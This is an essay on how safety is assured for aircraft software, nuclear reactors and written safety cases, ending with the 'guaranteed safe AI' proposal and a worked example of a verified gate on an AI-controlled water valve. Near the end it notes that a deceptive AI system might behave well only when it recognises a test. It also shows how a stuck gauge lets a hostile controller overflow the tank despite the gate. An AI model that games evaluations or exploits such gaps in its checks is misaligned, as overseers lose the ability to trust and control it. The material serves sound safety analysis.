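Most of the software on a passenger aircraft has no proof as complete as seL4's. Regulators approve it under a rule that applies to nearly all of the aircraft's systems. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that every such condition is "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause it.

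*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. This means an average probability of about one in a billion (10<sup>-9</sup>) or less per flight hour.

### Where the figure comes from

British regulators derived the target in the 1960s for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them. Each condition was therefore allowed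 a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

Fleets have grown since then. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system failing at exactly this rate has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, about ten catastrophes would be expected across the fleet, which is hard to reconcile with "not expected to happen". The FAA replies that the figures aren't accident-rate goals, and that it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. Meeting the number also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

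For hardware, engineers can often support such a figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts. For example, a backup part might have a hidden fault one-thousandth of the time, and the main part might fail once in a million hours. If the two faults are independent, the aircraft loses both parts about once in a billion hours, and ordinary testing can establish the figure for each part. The calculation is unreliable if the faults are not independent, and one fire or one careless mechanic can disable both parts.

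Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistakes, so running the same program on a second computer doesn't protect against them.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in T hours of testing is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in a billion, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5% for a program that only just meets the target:

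e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours

One computer running day and night would need about 340,000 years to complete the test. Ten thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century, and they would be carrying passengers during the test. Any software update during that time would also change the system being tested.

In two 1993 papers, researchers worked out what the safety target meant for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a slightly different requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years on average.

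Littlewood and Strigini asked what a person with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion failure-free hours.

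Someone who already had good reason to trust the software would need less testing, but a good enough reason is hard to find. A company might point out that its development method has always worked. By a similar calculation, after n successes in n projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next program misses the target, even if we generously assume that the earlier ones all met it.

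Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an experimental program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met their target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent errors get fixed first, and the rest can be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

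### Several versions of the same program

Engineers can also have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, a rate engineers could calculate without having to observe it directly.

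But programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even if teams make different mistakes, some inputs are harder to handle, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

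Testers also can't confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates. If each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate of joint failure might be once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and the engineers would think the system was about a thousand times safer than it is. Separate versions do improve reliability, but nobody can show that they improve it enough to meet the safety target.

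### What DO-178C requires instead

Nobody demonstrates the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft software. Manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts as a way of meeting its rules. It assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, and each level comes with a list of objectives, such as documenting requirements, tracing them to the code and testing the code against them. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, set the number of objectives beside the matching failure rates:

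| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10<sup>-9</sup> | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10<sup>-7</sup> | B | 69 |
| Major | 10<sup>-5</sup> | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10<sup>-3</sup> | D | 26 |

Level A has two more objectives than level B and requires more of them to be checked by someone outside the development team, but its permitted failure rate is 100 times lower. All the objectives concern whether the software is correct, and it isn't obvious how two more could make failures a hundred times rarer.

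In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) paraphrase DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called this a caricature. They would rather regulators admit how much confidence the evidence supports. If that isn't enough, society can decide to accept a weaker target, at least for the first years of a system's life, or do without the system. They also complain that the industry doesn't record how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

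Ashmore (2014) makes a different criticism in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. If so, anyone who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

The best defence of the practice is its record. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reported that nobody had yet ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. Rushby credits this partly to conditions outside the standard: investigators study every accident, a few experienced companies do most of the work, and aircraft change slowly and resemble one another. This record is weaker evidence for a new kind of system, and AI developers, who release new models every few months, meet few of these conditions.

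Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, also gives a theoretical defence, which he traces to Littlewood. More checking can make us more confident that software has no faults, even though it can't show that the software fails at some tiny rate. Software without faults never fails, so if engineers are justifiably 90% confident that it is faultless, the chance of any failure during the fleet's life is at most 10%. This matches the 10% that Littlewood and Strigini calculated for a system that fails once in a billion hours.

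I think this argument explains the standard, but it doesn't establish the 90% figure. It is a version of the two-term bound from the first section, with "the software has no faults" as the assumption. It leaves open how badly things go if that assumption is false, and a faulty program could fail in its first month.

### Proof as evidence

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets manufacturers use formal proof in place of some tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus had already done this, with regulators' permission, for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and a military transport aircraft. An engineer writes down exactly what a small piece of code should compute, the code is produced in a separate step, and a tool tries to prove that the code matches the description. The proofs took less effort overall than the tests they replaced, mainly because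 engineers could easily repeat them after a change.

Airbus proved only that individual pieces of code met their detailed requirements. It wrote the higher-level requirements in ordinary language and tested whether the assembled software met them. Engineers must also justify every assumption behind a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send, but a reading can fall within that range and still be wrong.

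### Who can compel a manufacturer

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator approves the design by issuing a type certificate. This gives the regulator far more power than the Orange Book's evaluators had, because a manufacturer that fails can't sell to other customers instead.

The FAA authorises the manufacturer's own employees to do most of the checking, which includes inspecting designs and approving documents on its behalf. Rushby concedes that this may look like a conflict of interest, but notes that these employees know the system better than outsiders and that the FAA couldn't otherwise provide enough inspectors. Unlike the FAA, European regulators charge manufacturers for certification.

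After certification, manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures. If the regulator finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect, repair or modify the aircraft. It can also ground the whole fleet. America's accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), are independent of the FAA, but they can only recommend changes.

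### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this whole process, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

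On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

In both crashes, MCAS did what its requirements specified. Neither more testing of the code against those requirements nor a proof would have found anything wrong. Moy and Ledinot had claimed in 2013 that nobody had died because of "faulty implementation of software requirements" since 1992. The MAX crashes don't contradict that narrow claim, which doesn't cover deaths caused by faults in the requirements themselves.

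In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance then in force, the FAA asked designers to assume that any single part might fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure the aircraft could still land safely. Yet Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A single sensor was acceptable for a major condition because the crew was expected to cope.

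Boeing based that classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor moving the tail. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this by moving the tail in a simulator, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the real flights, that fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once.

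The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its own investigation in September 2020. Official guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the outcome catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result and didn't report it.

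Boeing also changed MCAS during development so that it could operate at low speeds and move the tail about four times as far in one activation. The FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the low-speed change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived this group.

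### From the first crash to the reform law

The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash. Instead, in November 2018, it issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told pilots how to respond if the tail moved on its own but didn't name MCAS. An internal FAA analysis estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In effect, it accepted a residual risk, the risk left after all the constraints are in place, and relied on pilots to keep it small for a few months.

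China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA grounded it two days after China and allowed flights again in November 2020, under a directive that required Boeing's new software. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

Much of this was an enforcement gap. The FAA had the legal power to compel Boeing to do almost anything, but it depended on Boeing's staff to tell it what to ask for. The assumption about pilots was an ordinary model gap, and an outsider with the simulator result might well have spotted it.

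Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say in which of their employees may act on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with those employees. The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers because it doesn't have the staff to do that work itself.

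The law also led to changes in the guidance on pilots. In its 2024 circular, the FAA asks manufacturers to document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to a failure. Manufacturers must also check with pilots and other specialists that the crew will notice the warning and have time to act, and must consider changing the system if not. The agency still doesn't think anyone can calculate the probability of a crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly, so the final figure can still leave out crew error, one of the more likely things to go wrong.

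### Machine learning

DO-178C works by tracing requirements to code, and machine learning breaks that link. Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to recognise runways in camera images. Nobody can write down exactly what every runway looks like, and none of the network's millions of numbers corresponds to a requirement by itself. Engineers could verify that the computer runs the network correctly and still not know whether the network will recognise a wet runway at dusk.

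The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence about the training as well. In guidance from 2024, it asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test how well the results carry over to new data. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with a person, but not more autonomous ones.

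In November 2025, EASA turned this approach into its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA took comments on it until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Such proposals are only stated constraints, and manufacturers still have to satisfy the existing certification rules to use machine learning in an aircraft's systems.

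The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI is similarly gradual, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. It distinguishes a system whose training is finished before approval from one that keeps learning in service, because the second may no longer be the system the regulator approved. Neither agency has found a way to test a neural network to one failure in a billion hours. A neural network would need as many hours of testing as any other software, and it is even less likely to have a full specification that it could be proved to meet.

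## Nuclear reactors and the written safety case

No reactor has been proved safe, and nobody can test one for a million years. Unlike aircraft, though, most reactors have a physical containment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes three barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system holds the tubes, and a containment building encloses the cooling system.

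All three barriers depend on cooling. After operators stop the chain reaction, the fuel initially gives off about 7% of its full-power heat, and it needs cooling long afterwards. Without cooling, the tubes fail, the fuel melts, and the resulting heat and gas can eventually break the containment building. Switching a reactor off is therefore not enough to make it safe, and losing one water supply can breach barriers that look independent.

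In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, making those accidents unlikely, and using containment and distance to protect people if one happened. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that engineers couldn't yet estimate how likely such accidents were. They instead designed plants to survive certain severe hypothetical accidents, and did not determine how much risk remained.

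### A small event tree

Probabilistic risk assessment was the attempt to measure that remaining risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a way to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Analysts start with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and draw an event tree that splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails.

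Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. Siu and colleagues use that figure as an illustration, and the other numbers here are invented. The plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails 2% of the time, so both fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of outages if the failures are independent. Batteries then keep the cooling going for a few hours, but in 10% of cases outside power doesn't return in time to prevent core damage. The containment building fails in 10% of the cases where the core is damaged.

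| Outcome | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.9996 | about 0.05 |
| Both generators fail, but power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 1.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Core damage, containment holds | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 1.8 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Core damage, containment fails | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |

Adding the last two rows gives a core-damage frequency of two in a million per year. A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences. It also replaces guesses like my 2% with estimates from fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

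If a bad batch of fuel stops both generators in 0.2% of outages, the core-damage frequency rises sixfold. Early estimates often ignored such shared causes of failure. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a 1966 claim by General Electric that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of catastrophic failure, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years.

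### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The first full assessment of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, which a team under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed in 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators had concentrated on a break in the largest cooling pipe, but Rasmussen's team changed engineers' ideas about the danger by finding that small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several backups could matter more.

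The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. It had too little data, dealt poorly with common causes and used some incorrect statistics. On the other hand, it didn't account for people's ability to improvise. Operators at the Browns Ferry plant had improvised in 1975, after a worker testing for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables of its safety systems.

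Lewis and colleagues added that no event tree can be mathematically complete, so analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out is small. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience already showed.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed with the Lewis committee about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overestimated the risk and, at worst, had underestimated it by a factor of less than four. The NRC sided with Lewis, and in January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) saying that the commission no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimates as reliable.

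Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a pump failed, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators thought the system contained too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

The accident combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities didn't adequately reflect these three factors, even though Rasmussen's team had identified them all as important. The risk assessment was therefore a useful guide to which accidents to worry about, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk.

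### The American safety goals

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC spent years deciding how much risk was acceptable. An industry group proposed limiting the chance of serious core damage to one in 10,000 per reactor per year, so that accidents like Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades nationwide.

The final policy, issued in 1986, set its limits by comparison with other risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Other accidents killed about one American in 2,000 each year, so the limit is about one in two million a year. A similar limit of 0.1% applies to cancer deaths within ten miles.

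A 1983 draft had also included a limit of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The commissioners dropped this, but proposed for further study a limit of less than one large release of radioactive material in a million reactor-years. If a reactor has a one-in-10,000 chance of a core melt each year, its containment building must hold in 99% of core melts to meet the proposed limit on releases. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee asked for a minimum of only 90%.

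The NRC describes the 1986 policy as "not a regulation", though it influenced later decisions about which safety improvements to require. Nobody could close a plant simply because its calculated risk exceeded the goals. The 1983 draft left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. Engineers have records of how often pumps break, but no comparable records for a saboteur looking for a plant's weakest point.

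### Predictions and the accident record

Siu and colleagues collected recent risk assessments for 61 American reactors. The estimates of core-damage frequency ranged from four in a million to one in 10,000 per year and averaged about one in 20,000. With roughly 95 reactors in operation, that average would mean one core-damage accident in the United States about every 210 years.

Raju counts eight commercial reactors worldwide that suffered core damage in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. At the American average, we would expect fewer than one over the same number of reactor-years. The makers of newer designs estimated much lower rates still, between one and seven in ten million per year. Raju calculates that the record rules out a rate of one in ten million with more than 99.99999999999999999999% confidence.

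There are good reasons not to take that last figure literally. It treats accidents as independent, but three of the eight reactors were at Fukushima and failed because of the same tsunami. It also compares predictions for new reactors with the record of old ones. Siu and colleagues object that any such estimate treats all reactors as alike, although designs, sites and rules differ and plants have improved after each accident. Raju replies that the conclusion holds even if Fukushima counts as one accident or safety improves exponentially.

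The American record is weaker evidence against the estimates. It includes one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17%, so the accident doesn't refute the estimates. The data are also consistent with a rate many times higher. No realistic amount of operating experience could confirm the makers' figures, which depend on the analysts having thought of nearly everything that could go wrong.

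Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, say that a risk assessment doesn't predict the future, and that an accident rated unlikely doesn't necessarily prove the assessment wrong. This is true, but it makes the total risk estimate very hard to check. Siu and colleagues give more weight to what assessments reveal about particular plants. American assessments had shown, for instance, that a complete loss of electrical power was one of the most dangerous events for a reactor.

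### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant. The plant's designers had originally assumed a maximum of about 3 metres, and its owner, TEPCO, had later raised the figure to about 6. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and many of the generators and electrical panels were in basements.

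The tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Raju calculates that if the generators failed independently, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

Any competent analyst would know that one flood could disable generators in neighbouring basements, but the calculation includes this risk only if someone adds the flood and estimates how often it comes. In the event tree above, suppose that once in a thousand years a flood cuts outside power, disables both generators and keeps repair crews away. This would add one in a thousand to the yearly core-damage frequency, an increase 500 times the original total.

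TEPCO knew such a wave was possible. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a type of earthquake that government scientists considered possible could send a 15.7-metre tsunami over the site. Managers asked a professional society to study the method further and didn't build defences in the meantime. The company gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

In July 2012, the Japanese parliament's independent inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made. It found that the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami rising above the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, and hadn't made TEPCO act. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on the industry's expertise. In the 1990s, a government safety commission had asked the operators to help write the justification for its decision that plants needn't prepare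 for a long loss of power.

The Fukushima accident began with a gap in the safety model, which weak enforcement left uncorrected. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority and required every plant to meet new standards before restarting. The authority refused a restart for the first time in November 2024, at the Tsuruga plant, because the operator couldn't rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

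### The safety case in Britain

British regulators put the burden of proof on the operator more explicitly. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 released radioactive material over northern England, Britain began to license commercial nuclear sites. The nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt the safety case, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

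A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A reactor operator might argue that the reactor will stay cool if outside power fails, explain how the backups would cool it, and cite test results, calculations and maintenance records. Barriers and risk assessments also serve as evidence. The operator must also reduce risk until any further improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

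The operator writes the safety case because it knows the plant best and has to run it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the case and can withhold permission to build, start or restart a reactor. In 2018 the owner of the Hunterston B plant in Scotland found more cracks in a reactor's graphite core than the safety case allowed for. The reactor stayed shut down for more than two years while the company prepared a new case, and the regulator then allowed it to run for only about six months before another inspection.

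Under this arrangement, an unconvincing argument immediately disadvantages whoever wrote it, because the regulator doesn't need to prove that the reactor is dangerous.

### Piper Alpha

Offshore oil companies in Britain had no such duty in July 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 people died. A day crew had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. The night crew didn't know this and started the pump, which leaked gas. The platform's fire walls couldn't withstand an explosion, and nearby platforms went on pumping oil and gas towards the fire.

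A judge, Lord Cullen, led the public inquiry. His 1990 report found that government inspectors had examined the platform shortly before the accident, but too superficially to test its safety. They worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for encouraging oil production. Japan's inquiry described much the same conflict of interest in 2012.

Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case for every platform, chiefly to satisfy itself that its operations were safe. He also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over from the department. Regulations in 1992 required operators to write these safety cases and have the regulator accept them, and running a platform without an accepted case is a crime.

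### The Nimrod review

A safety case can also fail completely. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case was only about two years old.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, published his review of the loss in 2009. BAE Systems had written the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. The company left about 40% of the identified hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the safety case without having read the reports. BAE Systems had listed a hazard in the compartment where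 the fire probably began, but assessed it as improbable.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the deaths. He thought many other safety cases had also become paperwork. Consultants wrote long documents in obscure language to meet a contract, and the people who flew or repaired the equipment seldom contributed. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what somebody has already decided.

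He proposed shorter documents in plain language, written mainly by the organisation that uses the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers rather than reassurance. The ministry created a more independent Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made named senior officers personally responsible for safety. Feakins and colleagues report that it considered risk cases but rejected them.

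The new name might have helped a little, but an author who expects to find no risks can still write a careless risk case. The more serious weakness was that nobody with the power to ground the aircraft had read the argument sceptically. The ministry was the customer, the operator and the authority that accepted the case, so it had little to gain from rejecting it.

### Where the power to enforce comes from

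The regulator's strongest power is licensing. A company can't earn anything from a reactor it isn't allowed to start, so it has to satisfy the regulator first. This works partly because reactors are huge, take years to build and can't be moved. The regulator knows where every commercial reactor is, and nobody can quickly make a copy of one.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) power to close reactors has practical limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained that nearly four dozen operating American reactors had never met fire protection rules that the NRC adopted in 1981. The NRC granted exemptions and later offered plants an alternative based on risk assessment. It was never likely to close almost half of the country's reactors over the rules, because people depended on the electricity.

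Resident inspectors give the regulator information that doesn't come from the operator's reports. Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own staff at power plants, normally at least two at each site, with access to the control room, the records and the workers. Inspectors like these could have noticed a permanently disconnected pump, but they might not have noticed that the tsunami risk was underestimated. America has fewer than 60 sites, so about 120 people can cover them all.

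Liability is meant to give operators their own reason to be careful. Many countries make the operator pay for damage from a nuclear accident even if nobody proves negligence, and forbid victims to sue the operator's suppliers. In the United States, the operator's insurance and contributions from all reactor owners cover roughly $16 billion, and federal law limits the industry's liability to that amount.

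Raju sees the industry's resistance to liability as a sign that it doesn't believe its own figures. One manufacturer estimated the chance of a large radioactive release at about six in a hundred million per year. At that rate, even a $500 billion accident would cost only about $30,000 per reactor per year on average. The resistance is some evidence for Raju's view, but a company may sensibly refuse even a very small risk of bankruptcy.

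Liability deters a company much less once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but TEPCO couldn't pay for the Fukushima accident on its own, and the government had to take control of the company in 2012. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen, more than any of them could ever earn. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

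A written safety case depends on slow change. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because similar pumps have run for decades. A reactor's safety case can stay largely valid for years because the operator must get significant changes approved. At Hunterston, the regulator could spend months examining one graphite core because its cracks would be almost the same at the end.

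## The proposal to build AI with mathematical safety guarantees

AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that spent as long on each one as on Hunterston's graphite core would always be behind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that computers check most of the safety argument. They want an AI system to come with a mathematical guarantee about its effects on the world, in a form outsiders can verify. The 17 researchers behind the proposal include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

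Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't guarantee safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its restrictions within a day. Testing also relies on the system meeting similar inputs in use, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare the problem with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

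### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system took a given action. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

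Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
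| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a reliable limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier of at least Level 8, which can report after a finite time how much it has left unchecked. Automated searches for failures, like most current testing, are below that level.

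The containment theorem doesn't rule out the verifier, because the verifier may reject any action it can't prove safe. The verifier also doesn't need to understand how the AI system reached its answer. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest that even an inscrutable system could be made to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. They call provable safety the only path that guarantees controlled artificial general intelligence. In the 2024 paper, they and their co-authors allow that there may be other routes.

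### A worked example

Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a town's water tank. The tank is 300 cm deep, and the pumps run dry if the level falls below 50 cm. Once a minute, the system reads the level, h, and requests an inflow, u, between 0 and 10 cm per minute. Nobody can predict exactly how much water the town will use, d, but it is always between 2 and 6 cm per minute. The world model is then:

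next level = h + u − d, where 2 ≤ d ≤ 6

The specification is that the level always stays between 50 and 300 cm. A gate passes the request to the valve only if it is safe for every possible d. The level ends up highest if the town uses 2 cm and lowest if it uses 6 cm, so the gate checks that

h + u − 2 ≤ 300 and h + u − 6 ≥ 50

If a request fails either test, a simple backup controller takes over for that minute. It sets the inflow to 6 cm if the level is 175 cm or less, and otherwise closes the valve. An inflow of 6 cm never lowers the level and raises it by at most 4 cm, while a closed valve lowers it by at most 6 cm. Whichever controller acts, a level that starts within the limits is still within them a minute later. The same is true of every following minute, so the level always stays within the limits.

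A person can check this proof in a few minutes, and it makes no claim about how the AI system chooses its requests. The system could have a trillion parameters and be trying to flood the town, and the tank still wouldn't overflow. But the proof assumes that:

- the town never uses more than 6 cm or less than 2 cm per minute, even if a pipe bursts
- the gauge shows the true level
- the valve delivers the inflow that the gate approved
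- the gate's computer works correctly, and the AI system can't reach the valve any other way
- the level is within the limits at the start.

Suppose the gauge sticks at 100 cm while the tank fills to 295 cm, and the AI system requests the full 10 cm. The gate calculates that the level will be at most 108 cm and approves the request. If the town uses only 2 cm, the real level reaches 303 cm and the tank overflows. A designer can easily allow for a gauge that is off by a few centimetres, but needs a second gauge to guard against one that sticks.

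The specification is also narrow. If the same AI system controlled the chlorine supply, it could poison the town while keeping the water level within its limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for doubts about the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

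(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If ε is one in a million per minute for the tank, a proof that holds forever in the model guarantees at least a 99.86% chance of avoiding an accident over a day, but only about 59% over a year and 0.5% over ten years. The true chance may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident.

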